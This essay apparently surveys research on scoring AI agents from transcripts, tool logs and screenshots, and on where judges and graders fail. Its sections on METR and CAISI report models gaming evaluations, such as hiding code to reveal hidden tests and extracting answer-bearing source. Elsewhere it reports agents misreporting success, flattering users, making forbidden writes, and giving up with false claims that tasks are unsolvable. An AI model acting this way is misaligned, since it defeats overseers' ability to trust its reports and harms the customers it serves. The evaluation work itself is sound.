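To test the codebook, two of the researchers separately coded sentences from papers they had set aside. After a warm-up, their agreement on 15 sentences, measured by kappa, was 0.53 for actions and 0.48 for sub-actions. They then discussed unclear definitions for about an hour and a half and added explicit boundary rules. On 20 new sentences, kappa was 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for sub-actions. The improvement is encouraging, but with only 20 sentences, a single disagreement shifts raw agreement by five percentage points.

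The test on real runs was harder. Two people coded 90 quotations from agents' transcripts.

| Level of the codebook | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 86% | 0.81 |
| Sub-action | 48% | 0.44 |
| Finest category | 30% | 0.27 |

Raw agreement and kappa are close at the finer levels because, with dozens of codes to choose from, coders seldom match by chance. These figures support using the codebook to compare broad profiles of agents, but not to count specific behaviours. Gao and colleagues likewise say that fine-grained uses need more validation. They also acknowledge that problems may arise because research papers tend to describe what designers intended an agent to do ("the agent reflects") and may omit small behaviours that appear only in the logs.

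Language models applied the finest categories more consistently, with kappas between 0.59 and 0.76 for pairs of models. But when Gao and colleagues compared the models with human labels on 36 quotations, the kappas were only 0.27 to 0.33. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models can apply a code consistently with one another in a way that people would not recognise.

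Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, start from the logs instead. They use language models for each stage of grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers derive their categories from the data rather than from a prior hypothesis. In open coding, a model labels incidents in one run and attaches a short quotation to each label. In axial coding, a model groups the labels from a batch of runs into categories and relates them to each other. Another model merges these into a running codebook. The process continues until saturation, when two consecutive batches add almost nothing new. The last stage, theoretical coding, then turns the codebook into an account of why runs succeed or fail.

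On three benchmarks, the resulting codebooks covered between 74% and 91% of the failure types that human experts had identified, and included some that the experts had missed. In a simulated-household test, for example, some agents produced no action when one was required, whereas the experts' nearest categories assumed that the agent had tried something. Another language model decided whether each category matched, so the percentages depend on its judgement. Saturation is also weaker evidence of completeness than it sounds, because the model that maintains the codebook is instructed to merge new categories with old ones whenever they are compatible. New categories may therefore become rarer partly because there are more old ones to merge them with.

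Some of the most useful codes describe combinations of acts. In a set of web-browsing runs, Lu and colleagues found that clicking a visible button was associated with success, but clicking one and then declaring the task complete without checking was associated with failure. Coding each click on its own would put both in the same category.

### Two ways to count refusals

The unit of analysis matters just as much in the AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, which summarises the 6,390 hacking runs described earlier. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's detector for policy violations in 30%. Several agents gave up on difficult tasks, and in about 30% of their messages they said that the task could not be solved with the information provided. Two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, despite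 instructions to call one in every turn.

The two figures of 30% are not comparable because one is a share of attempts and the other a share of messages, and a single run can contribute hundreds of messages. The fuller case study, the AI Security Institute's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025), describes its results as preliminary.

Dubois and colleagues, who include staff from the institute, have since turned this kind of work into a procedure. Evaluators state the purpose of the analysis, organise the logs, read some of them, and narrow the question to signals a coder could observe. They then build a scanner, validate it against human labels, and use the results. Their guide's example is a scanner for refusals in another set of hacking tasks. The first version searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but missed many refusals because models worded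 them differently. The second used a language model and a rubric with four codes: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and critical refusal.

In validation on 400 samples, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 matched the human label 99.0% of the time across the four codes. While reviewing the results, however, the researchers noticed agents that abandoned a task after claiming that it was unsolvable or that the test environment was broken. They then rewrote the definition of indirect refusal to include agents that abandon a task as unsolvable. A scanner can therefore match human labels almost perfectly even when the manual omits a relevant behaviour, because the human labeller uses the same definitions.

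The change also makes published figures hard to compare. In the institute's profile of the 6,390 runs, an agent that stops and says the task cannot be solved counts as resigning, but under the revised rubric it counts as refusing. Its refusal rate could rise sharply without any change in its behaviour.

Dubois and colleagues recommend that human raters see neither the scanner's verdicts nor the results the researcher hopes for, and that several raters score subjective codes. In their own example, one researcher labelled the samples because they considered refusal relatively objective. But they had to redefine refusal, which suggests that a second coder would have been worthwhile.

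Coders using a manual can also detect the absence of a behaviour, which a search for suspicious phrases cannot do. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) studied an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that guided people through reflection on their careers. Two human coders first showed they could apply the coding scheme reliably. The researchers then validated language models against the human labels, separately for each type of code, and used the models to code all 17,930 turns. Such checks are necessary because automatic judges can disagree with human verdicts often. In one exercise published by the AI Security Institute, two automatic judges did so at average rates of about 23% and 28%.

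The career agent followed rules that were easy to check, such as a limit on reply length. Its instructions also told it not to flatter people and to challenge them gently, but it praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. The researchers noticed the missing challenges only because they had looked for one in every turn, since a reader would not notice the pattern from any single reply.

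### The same children, with more or less of the recording

Coders can apply a manual only to what the record contains. Fong and colleagues compared human ratings of 87 classroom videos in Hong Kong with GPT-5's ratings of the transcripts. They expected the closest match on how teachers extend children's thinking through language, since a transcript preserves the words. The ratings converged on the quality of teachers' feedback, but were generally closer on emotional support than on instruction. The reason is hard to know because both the coder and the record differed between the two sets of ratings.

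In *Towards Automated Clinical Behavioral Coding with Large Language Models*, Prescott, Kommineni and colleagues (2026) kept the coder the same and varied the record. They worked with the Brief Observation of Social Communication Change (BOSCC), a 12-minute session of play and conversation that specialists use to track changes in autistic children during treatment. Their 163 recordings were of 38 children aged about four. Seven had an autism diagnosis, 16 had other developmental delays and 15 were developing typically.

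Human coders had divided each recording into two six-minute segments and scored them from 0 to 5 by answering a series of yes-or-no questions. Prescott and colleagues put the same questions to language models for two items. The first covers whether the child takes part in exchanges on a topic, contributing at least twice, and the second covers whether the child repeats or echoes phrases in an unusual way. The table gives the results for Gemma 4 12B, the strongest model overall. Each figure is an average over the possible outcomes of the questions, so a model cannot score well by always choosing the most common one.

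| What the model received | Exchanges on a topic | Echoed or stereotyped speech |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic transcript | 28.9% | 20.6% |
| Transcript with speaker labels | 33.6% | 25.9% |
| Transcript with speaker labels, plus audio | 34.1% | 18.0% |
| Audio only | 15.6% | 16.7% |
| Random guessing | 14.3% | 16.7% |

Speaker labels improved 12 of the 14 results across all models and settings. One version of Qwen3.5-9B rose from 15.9% to 33.6% on exchanges, probably because a coder cannot easily count the child's contributions without knowing who is speaking. The labelled transcripts also marked unintelligible speech, which may explain some of the improvement.

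The audio results are less informative. Gemma received each transcript in one piece but received the audio as twelve 30-second clips, and the researchers combined its answers afterwards. An exchange that ran across two clips could easily look like two fragments. The poor scores may therefore come from the way the researchers cut the recordings, or from the model's weak audio processing, and do not show that the sound lacks useful evidence. In addition, only one person coded each segment for the reference scores, so nobody knows how well a second human coder would have matched them.

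Even the best result is far too low for clinical use. Prescott and colleagues found that some of the mistakes came from misapplying the manual. In one session, the examiner asked which door to open, the child answered "number one", and the examiner asked where number one was. The model did not treat this as one continuous exchange, which was stricter than the rule required. Other mistakes came from speech recognition. One child said "A cookie!", but the speech recogniser transcribed it as "I'm cookie", and the model coded it as an unusual way for a child to refer to herself.

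## Does the verdict change with access to the final state, the conversation or the tool log?

A test of an AI agent can store every message, every tool call and the final database, so researchers can score the same run several times from different records. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) did this with 2,160 customer-service runs. The two usual methods, comparing the final state with a gold answer and having a language model read the transcript, gave the same verdict on only 56.2% of the runs.

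### Four ways to score the same run

The runs come from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Again the agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy and can read and change a database. Im used 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks. Two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, attempted each task three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,160 runs. In one condition the agent worked unaided. In the other three, Im added safeguards that checked each change to the database before it happened.

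| Evaluator | What it received from the run | What it compared this with |
|---|---|---|
| Final-state scoring | The finished database and the agent's actions | The gold database and a list of required actions |
| LLM judge | Messages, tool calls and tool outputs | The customer's reason for making contact |
| LLM judge with policy | The same | The same, plus the full policy |
| Trace check | Whether the agent changed the database | Whether the task called for a change |

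Final-state scoring needs a gold answer for every task. A company whose agent is serving customers rarely has these answers, because nobody has worked out in advance how each conversation should end, so it tends to rely on a judge. The trace check, which Im calls a boundary evaluator, is a simple rule that uses no language model and fails a run if the agent wrote to the database when the task required no change, or wrote nothing when the task required a change.

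In one airline run, a customer asks to cancel a reservation. The policy does not allow it, so the agent should refuse. Instead, GPT-4.1-mini calls the cancellation tool without confirming that the conditions for cancelling are met. The database records the cancellation and the conversation ends politely.

Final-state scoring fails this run because the reservation should still be active. That verdict doesn't identify the fault, since it would be the same if the agent had changed the wrong booking. The judge receives the customer's request, the tool call that carried it out and a friendly ending, and passes the run. Because the judge had the tool call, a missing record doesn't explain the pass. The trace check finds a write where the task called for none, so it fails the run and labels it a "premature commitment".

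Across the whole study, final-state scoring failed 1,007 runs, and the judge passed 929 of them. The judge failed only 17 runs that final-state scoring passed. It passed about 96% of all runs, so its agreement with final-state scoring was barely above the 53% it would have reached by passing every run (Cohen's kappa was about 0.07).

Im also had the judge score every run twice, and the two verdicts matched 98.2% of the time. The judge's errors are therefore stable, but high agreement is expected from a judge that passes nearly everything. Two verdicts drawn at random at the same pass rate would match about 90% of the time.

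### Which evaluator was right?

Two people labelled 120 of the runs without seeing the gold answers or any evaluator's verdict. They answered three questions: whether the agent handled the request correctly (kappa 0.69), whether it complied with the policy (0.32), and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone (0.48). They then met to clarify the policy question and labelled it again. Raw agreement on that question rose from 65% to 74%, but kappa stayed at about 0.31. They settled the remaining disagreements, 80 of the 360 labels, by discussion.

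The table compares the automatic evaluators with the final human labels. Im weighted the percentages to represent all 2,160 runs. The judges here read complete transcripts.

| Evaluator | Agrees on the task | Agrees on the decision to write | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state scoring | 81.8% | 75.8% | 0 | 9 |
| Trace check | 76.6% | 70.8% | 0 | 2 |
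| GPT-4.1-mini judge | 60.4% | 58.1% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini judge with policy | 61.5% | 59.8% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol judge | 73.7% | 67.3% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol judge with policy | 58.0% | 55.7% | 0 | 40 |

In the main experiment, Im had shortened long transcripts, and the GPT-4.1-mini judge passed all 11 forbidden writes. It still passed 10 with complete transcripts, so missing text explains very little of its leniency. Adding the policy document left the small judge as lenient as before and made the strongest judge so strict that it failed most of the correct runs. On policy compliance, no evaluator did better than labelling every run "compliant", which would match the human labels on 68.8% of runs.

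The trace check scored perfectly on forbidden writes because of how Im defined them. A write counted as forbidden if the annotators judged the decision wrong and the benchmark expected no write. The trace check fails every run with an unexpected write, so it could not have missed any of the 11. A fairer comparison uses all 53 runs in which the annotators disagreed with the agent's decision about the database. Final-state scoring caught 40 of these, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy 34, the trace check 24, and GPT-4.1-mini 6. In 25 of the 29 runs that the trace check missed, the task called for a write, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

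The trace check also depends on someone knowing in advance whether a write should happen. Im suggests that companies could specify this for each type of request. That would work for requests that are always or never allowed, but an airline's answer to "please cancel my booking" depends on the fare, the insurance and the time of booking.

The study itself has other limits. Im, the only author, was one of the two annotators, and the other was a colleague. Both domains are customer service, and OpenAI made all the agents and judges. The sample of 11 forbidden writes is also very small. Even if the writes were independent, the 6 that GPT-5.6 Sol passed would be compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 23% to 83%. The finding that small judges pass nearly all such writes is more reliable than any ranking of the better evaluators.

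Incomplete records did cause problems for the safeguards. Unaided agents made forbidden writes in 11.1% of runs (19.3% in the airline domain and 0.8% in retail), and the safeguards brought no statistically significant reduction. A language model checked each proposed write, but the software gave it only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail run, this model rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it could not confirm that the order was still pending, as the status was at character 950. The software then blocked the change and ended the run, and the judge passed the run. Im found similar truncation in the material prepared for the human annotators and fixed it before they started.

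### The right result by the wrong path

Final-state scoring can also miss an agent's failure to verify a claim before acting on it. Suppose an airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking, and a customer says she booked this morning. The agent cancels without looking up the booking time. If she was telling the truth, the database ends up exactly as a careful agent would have left it. The trace check also passes the run, because the task called for a write and the agent made one.

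*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) calls a write a near miss, or latent failure, when the final state is correct but the agent made the write without first looking up a fact that the policy required it to check. The detector uses the tool log and ToolGuard, software that turns a written policy into short programs, each of which checks the conditions for a particular kind of write. For every write in a finished run, the detector runs the matching program and notes which facts the program has to look up. It then searches the earlier part of the log for calls that returned those facts. Often several tools can supply the same fact, and an earlier call to any of them is enough. A customer's own statement does not count as a lookup.

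Six models each completed 200 runs on a corrected version of the airline tasks. Near misses occurred in 8% to 17% of the runs with at least one write, depending on the model. These are shares of runs, although Im cites them as shares of state-changing calls. GPT-5's 17 near misses are 17.3% of its 98 runs with a write, but 8.5% of all 200 runs.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) counts calls only in runs that passed. With a plain agent, a required lookup was missing from 25.4% of successful writes in the airline domain, 47.6% in retail and none in telecom. These figures come from a different set-up, so they do not show that near misses are more common than Rabinovich and colleagues found.

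The rate also depends heavily on the detector. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near misses in 7%. A search program written by Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced those labels exactly. One written by GPT-5.1-Codex flagged 17% of one agent's runs and 20% of the other's, and most of its flags were wrong. The benchmark as published might also have produced a different rate, because the lookup that agents most often skipped relied on a flight-status tool that the researchers had added. The omission is still informative, since agents could also get the status from a flight search.

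Whether a near miss breaks the rules depends on the policy. If the policy only forbids late cancellations, an agent that believes an honest customer has arguably done nothing wrong. Im's annotators disagreed most about policy compliance, and they agreed to judge it by the state at the end of the conversation. Under that rule, a near miss would presumably count as compliant. But the same agent would also believe a dishonest customer. Rabinovich and colleagues describe a clinic's booking assistant whose customer mentions in passing that he is a Gold member, which affects the price. Virtually all the agents they describe skip the membership lookup.

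Some behaviour leaves evidence only in the conversation. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents on phone calls, points out that a final database snapshot cannot show whether an agent disclosed protected information. One of its rules requires the agent to offer to freeze a lost or stolen card before replacing it. The final database can show the new card, but not whether the agent made the offer.

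| Behaviour | Final state | Conversation without tool calls | Tool log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels a booking that the policy protects | Visible if there is a gold answer | Visible if the agent mentions it and the reader knows the policy | The call is visible, but the reader needs the policy and the booking details |
| Makes a permitted cancellation without checking | Not visible | Unreliable, since the agent may claim to have checked | Visible if the log includes lookups as well as writes |
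| Reads out another customer's details | Not visible | Visible if the reader can tell whose details they are | Shows at most that the agent retrieved them |
| Announces a refund that never went through | The missing refund is visible | The announcement is visible, but not that it is false | The failed or missing call is visible |

### What happens to capability scores when people read transcripts

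Transcripts can show that a score is too low. Kirgis and colleagues corrected τ-bench Airline, which nearly doubled the average score. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and that stronger agents failed relatively often. They then gave two judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the transcripts, the policy and the gold answers, and asked whether each failure was the benchmark's fault. GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 tasks and Claude flagged 33. When the researchers checked by hand, they found 25 faulty tasks, of which GPT-5 had flagged 23 and Claude 24.

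Some gold answers in τ²-bench required a cancellation that the policy forbade. On these tasks, final-state scoring and a trace check would both pass an agent that broke the policy and fail one that refused. Rabinovich and colleagues used a version in which an Amazon team had corrected errors, whereas Im used the version that the benchmark's developers maintain. Errors in that version's gold answers may therefore explain why final-state scoring failed some of the nine fully correct runs.

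Kirgis and colleagues also used transcripts to separate agents with similar scores. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy doesn't allow. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved about the same share of tasks in all five attempts, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. An airline would want to know this, since real customers would soon learn that pushing works.

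Cheating, by contrast, makes scores too high. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the AI-assisted tools CAISI built to find and fix cheating in its own tests. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case from CAISI's work in which agents on a hacking test found the answers in solutions published online. A grader that receives only the answer cannot distinguish this from a successful hack.

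Checking how a model succeeded can change a headline figure substantially. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tests. Not counting those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

After the review, METR had no usable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate under METR's standard rule was 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours, and the other two rules described earlier gave far higher figures.

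The three rules can give very different results. In an invented example, an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% if the five cheating attempts are left out. A time horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, so these tasks fall within the agent's horizon only if cheating counts as success.

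The first rule assumes that the agent would always have failed if it had been unable to cheat, the second that it would always have succeeded, and the third that it would have done as well as it did on the tasks where it didn't cheat. A transcript shows that the agent cheated, but usually not which assumption is right. Discarding the attempts where it cheated also left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, which is why the resulting estimate was so uncertain. METR therefore relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

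### Would better graders be enough?

Some critics think evaluators don't need to read transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that most of these problems are faults in the tests, so the final result should be enough once developers correct the gold answers and block the shortcuts. Another objection is that a success counts however the agent reached it. Critics who hold this view would test for costly or dangerous actions separately.

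Im's results give the critics some support, since final-state scoring agreed with the human labels on the task significantly more often than any judge that read complete transcripts. A better test can also make a near miss produce a wrong final state. If the simulated customer lies about when she booked, an agent that doesn't check will cancel a reservation it should have kept.

However, someone has to think of the lie first. Kirgis and colleagues argue that even rigorous designers cannot foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer and success becomes harder to define. The METR cases support this, because METR's graders had accepted solutions that reviewers later rejected. Kirgis and colleagues add that some differences do not affect the outcome. An agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gives the same answer as one that never considered it.

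This reply is stronger for discovering problems than for routine scoring. Once a reviewer has found a shortcut, the developers can often block it or write a rule that detects it, so nobody needs to read every later run to look for it. They still need to read some runs, because the next model may use a different shortcut.

A more practical objection is that nobody can read thousands of long transcripts, so evaluators will use language models, which make mistakes and cost money that could pay for more runs. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task. Their results only partly support this. With a detailed procedure, GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks, but it also flagged 12 sound ones, and the researchers had to separate the two by hand. Im's judges, which had the broader job of deciding whether a run had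 succeeded, did worse.

Longer runs cost more to judge. Im paid $6.96 for 240 verdicts from GPT-5.6 Sol, about three cents each, but half of those transcripts were under 12,000 characters. Runs on long software tasks can be millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), and evaluators may have to read them several times while they refine their criteria.

How accurate the reading has to be depends on its purpose. An evaluator who wants to know whether a coding agent ever deletes a database can tolerate false alarms, because there will be few enough to check by hand, but must not miss a case. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that an evaluator who wants to know whether cheating has inflated a score first compare how often it occurs in passed and failed runs. If nearly all the cheating is in failed runs, the score is probably not inflated by much, although the cheating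 may still be a reason not to deploy the agent.

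## What do screenshots add, and what do they leave out?

The airline agents in Im's study changed the database by calling named tools, so the tool log recorded each cancellation in words. An agent that operates a browser or a desktop moves a pointer and types. Its log may record only a click 412 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 300 from the top. An evaluator needs a record of the screen to find out what the agent clicked on.

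Test software can keep four kinds of record for such a run. A screenshot is a picture of the screen, usually taken once per step. The accessibility tree, which browsers build for screen readers, is a text outline of a page's headings, buttons and fields. The action list holds the clicks, keystrokes and scrolls that the agent issued. The fourth kind is the files and other stored data that the run leaves behind.

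### What each record can show

Suppose the spreadsheet agent now works through the graphical interface and then has to report the correction in an online form. The table lists four things that could go wrong.

| What happens | Screenshots | Accessibility tree | Action list | Files and stored data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pop-up covers the Save button and blocks the click | Visible if the pop-up is still open at the next capture | Usually lists the pop-up | An ordinary click on Save | The workbook on disk is unchanged |
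| The agent fills in the form but never submits it | A completed form, which can look like success | The text in each field | No click on Submit | The server has no new entry |
| The agent saves the workbook as CSV, a plain-text format | At most a file name in the title bar | The same | The choice of format, if the agent typed it | The wrong format |
| A warning appears and vanishes between two captures | Nothing | Nothing, if the software captures it at the same moments | Nothing | Only what the application itself logged |

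The action list records what the agent asked for, which may differ from what the application received. Even when no pop-up is in the way, the software that carries out the clicks can make mistakes. *cua-speedrun* (2026) checks for this with a desktop application that records the keyboard and mouse input it receives.

The CSV file would contain 48,250 but not the formula, and it would hold only one of the two sheets. The screen could still look correct until someone closed and reopened the workbook, so an evaluator needs the file itself. In *CoArena* (2026), judges can open each delivered file and replay the run step by step.

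Screenshots can miss brief events, just as an observer who checks on a child once a minute misses most of her glances. One task in *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through behavioural experiments, depends on how dots move across the screen. A single frame doesn't show this movement, so the test would need video or several screenshots per second. Video would not fully solve the problem, since Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Before Words, Beyond Speech*, found that vision models miss brief cues even in 12-second clips of young children.

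The evidence an evaluator needs often exists but isn't in the final screenshot. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a shopping run whose final screen showed cheap shoes. The accessibility tree showed that the page was a keyword search, not the category page, and listed prices above the limit. In a phone run, the agent chose a park and gave a plausible answer, but a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer park.

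Screenshots can also show whether the agent ever saw the information in its answer. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that confidently attributed a statement about burnout to the health website WebMD. The agent's screenshots show only a keyword search with loosely related results, and the statement appears in none of the screenshots.

Their benchmark has 220 web tasks in English and Korean and reports three rates. The task success rate is the share of tasks where the answer appears to complete the task. The evidence success rate counts only those where the required evidence also appeared during the run, and the grounded success rate counts only those where that evidence also supports the answer's main claims. An agent that correctly guesses a price from memory raises only the task success rate. But evidence on the screen doesn't prove that the agent used it.

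### What AgentRewardBench found

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 runs by four models on five web benchmarks. Experts reviewed each run's screenshots, actions and written reasoning to judge whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it repeated actions without making progress. When the screenshots weren't enough to decide, the experts could consult the accessibility tree or the website itself. On a subset that two experts labelled, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

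The researchers compared these labels with the benchmarks' own rules and with 12 LLM judges. They measured precision, the share of a grader's passes that the experts confirmed, and recall, the share of runs the experts judged successful that the grader also passed. The rules had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of 55.9%, so they rejected nearly half of the successful runs. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and failed an agent that gave it in a full sentence.

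Such errors can change rankings. On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, the experts gave the GPT-4o agent a success rate of 42.3% and the Qwen2.5-VL agent 33.3%. Under the rules, their rates were 25.6% and 29.5%, which put the Qwen2.5-VL agent ahead.

LLM judges made the opposite error. None reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures. Four models judged the runs twice, once with an accessibility tree of the final page and once with a screenshot of it.

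| Judge | Precision with tree | Precision with screenshot | Recall with tree | Recall with screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 68.1% | 83.1% | 80.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 69.4% | 81.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.5% | 64.5% | 86.1% | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 64.5% | 89.8% | 86.1% |

All four models recognised more of the successes with the tree than with the screenshot. Three were more precise with the screenshot, though two of them by less than a percentage point. When GPT-4o mini received both, its precision was 62.1%, lower than with the screenshot alone. Lù and colleagues suggest that the extra information distracted it, but the evidence for this is thin, because its recall rose to 81.7% and a score combining the two measures hardly changed.

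Without either input, GPT-4o mini still achieved a precision of 60.7% and a recall of 73.9%, so it was apparently basing much of its verdict on the agent's own account. Lù and colleagues describe errors that fit this explanation. One agent opened the wrong product and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge, which had no screenshot, accepted the claim. Another claimed to have applied a search filter after several failed attempts, and the judge repeated the claim. A third agent, asked to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box, left the cereal in the cart, but the judge reported a purchase.

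GPT-4o mini was even less reliable on the other two questions. More than nine in ten of its warnings about side effects were false alarms, regardless of what it was given. It found 59.1% of the repetitive runs when it had no view of the final page, but only 18.5% when it had a screenshot. A screenshot of the final page doesn't show loops, but it is unclear why including it would make loops in the actions harder to spot.

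These judges are now old. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the same judging method to phones. With Gemini 3 Flash, it reached 88.6% precision and 91.7% recall, although phone tasks may be easier to judge. Im points out that AgentRewardBench also does not show which types of failure each grader misses.

### How many screenshots does a judge need?

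Wang and colleagues tested judges on 931 runs on emulated Android phones. People had labelled each run as a success or a failure. The researchers varied the number of screenshots but kept the total input size roughly constant, so judges that received more images received smaller ones. The table gives each judge's accuracy.

| Screenshots | Share of original resolution | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
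|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | All | 87.1% | 83.8% |
| 16 | 1/4 | 91.2% | 86.5% |
| 48 | 1/16 | 90.6% | 85.6% |
| 192 | 1/64 | 86.6% | 82.3% |

Loss of detail is a better explanation for the drop in the last row than judges struggling with too many screenshots. Only 12 of the 931 runs had more than 48 screenshots. For nearly all the others, the judge received the same screenshots in both of the last two rows, but smaller in the last.

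Wang and colleagues found little difference between using evenly spaced screenshots and choosing them around informative events, such as typing or switching apps. With a limit of eight screenshots, GPT-5-mini was right on 89.6% of runs with even spacing and 89.3% with event-based selection.

In 48 runs, at least four of five judging methods that used GPT-5-mini gave the wrong verdict. The most common cause, in 12 of these runs, was what Wang and colleagues call last-frame anchoring, where the judge relies on the final screenshot and misses evidence that the agent completed the task earlier. In another seven, the agent had changed something that no screenshot showed.

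Desktop runs are much longer. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had annotators record 166 hours of work on Windows, Linux and macOS, with a median of 121 steps per task. Each annotator wrote two nearly identical instructions and recorded both tasks. The researchers then swapped the instructions between the two recordings to create failures that look like competent work. In one example, the instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, then recolouring and exporting it as requested.

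Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 50%. A judge scored 49.1% when given the instruction and only the final screenshot, and 57.7% when given the instruction and only the action list. The judge would probably do better with final screenshots on ordinary failures, such as crashes, which this test leaves out.

*AgentHorizon* also compares two ways of judging a long run. A direct judge receives every step at once, with the screenshots reduced in size. An agentic judge searches the files and chooses which screenshots to open. On the harder part of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 68.6% as a direct judge and 80.9% as an agentic one, opening about 12 images per run on average. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 77.6% as a direct judge and 70.4% as an agentic one. A strong model may be better at finding the screenshot that settles the verdict, but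 the two methods also differ in their software and in how they manage the model's input, so screenshot selection may not explain the results.

In another method, from Nam and colleagues, the judge first lists the text and visual details in each screenshot that could serve as evidence, then compares the list with the agent's claims. Agreement with human labels was 89–97% with this step and 58–72% when the same judge received the raw images. However, the judge can't use anything the list omits. In one case, the list left out details in a product photo that supported the agent's answer.

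*RiOSWorld* (2025), which tests whether computer-using agents take risky actions, found that screenshots generally made little difference to its judge's verdicts. The exceptions were office software, whose screens are complex, and account tasks, where the judge had to verify where the agent meant to click and type.

### Inspecting the machine after the run

If no screenshot shows a change, an evaluator can look for it on the machine. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from the company Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng, describes a language model evaluator that does this for desktop and web agents. The test software keeps the environment running after the agent stops. The evaluator can retrieve saved screenshots and files, take new screenshots, run read-only commands, and use the agent's browser session with its tabs still open.

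Suppose an agent has to export a workbook as a PDF. The action list shows that it issued the export command, and a file check shows whether a PDF exists. The evaluator has to open the PDF to check whether its contents match the workbook, because a recording shows them only if the agent opened the file itself.

*VeriCUA* describes two cases where judges other than the verifier were wrong. In the first, an agent recorded three clips when the user had asked for one video. Both other judges passed the run, but the verifier found the extra clips in the device's media store. In the second, an agent queued media in the order requested, but the other judges failed it because the proof was only in the app's database.

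An evaluator can alter the evidence while inspecting it. For example, it may change a document by opening it, or close a window that the agent left open. The NorthCUA team therefore preserves evidence of the final state before the inspection begins, and logs the evaluator's operations separately from the agent's. The evaluator supplements programmed checks where they are incomplete, but the team still uses programmed checks to score attempts during reinforcement learning.

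Live access doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of agents that modify web applications, uses a browser agent to try out and judge the result. Human annotators checked 300 of its verdicts. For 261, the browser agent's screenshots and actions gave them enough evidence, and they agreed exactly with 95.0% of the verdicts. For the other 39, they had to open the application themselves, and they agreed with only 38.5%. All the navigation errors they found were among these 39.

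An inspection after the run can't reliably reveal a change that the agent made and then undid, though a screenshot from the middle of the run might show it. Public websites also change after a run ends, so Nam and colleagues don't let their judge revisit the site and use only the screenshots from the run.

### What the pictures cost

Recordings need little storage space. All 166 hours of the *AgentHorizon* recordings take up 11.1 GB, or about 67 MB per hour. Discarding records to save space can be a mistake, since *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) warns that a failure can be impossible to diagnose later if the logs lack screenshots, tool responses or timestamps. Live inspection takes more resources than storage, because the test software can't release a machine until the evaluator has finished with it.

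Reading the record is more expensive than keeping it. As an agentic judge, GPT-5.5 processed about 514,000 input tokens per run, which cost 40 cents, or roughly $550 for all 1,373 items in *AgentHorizon*. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 1.4 million tokens and cost 62 cents per run. Human review is slower still. The company that supplied the recordings reported that the two main rounds of review took an average of 2.9 hours per recording.

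Screenshots also capture whatever else is on the screen. A tool log of the spreadsheet task might contain only the cells the agent read, but a screenshot could include customers' names in the next column or an email notification in the corner. Lù and colleagues had annotators create accounts for the purpose and banned personal messages and login secrets from the recordings. Wang and colleagues used emulated phones without real accounts. A company that monitors agents working for real customers can't keep real data off the screen this way. It could blur everything unrelated to the task, but the blurred areas might include the cell the agent damaged by mistake.

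## What does the model's written reasoning reveal?

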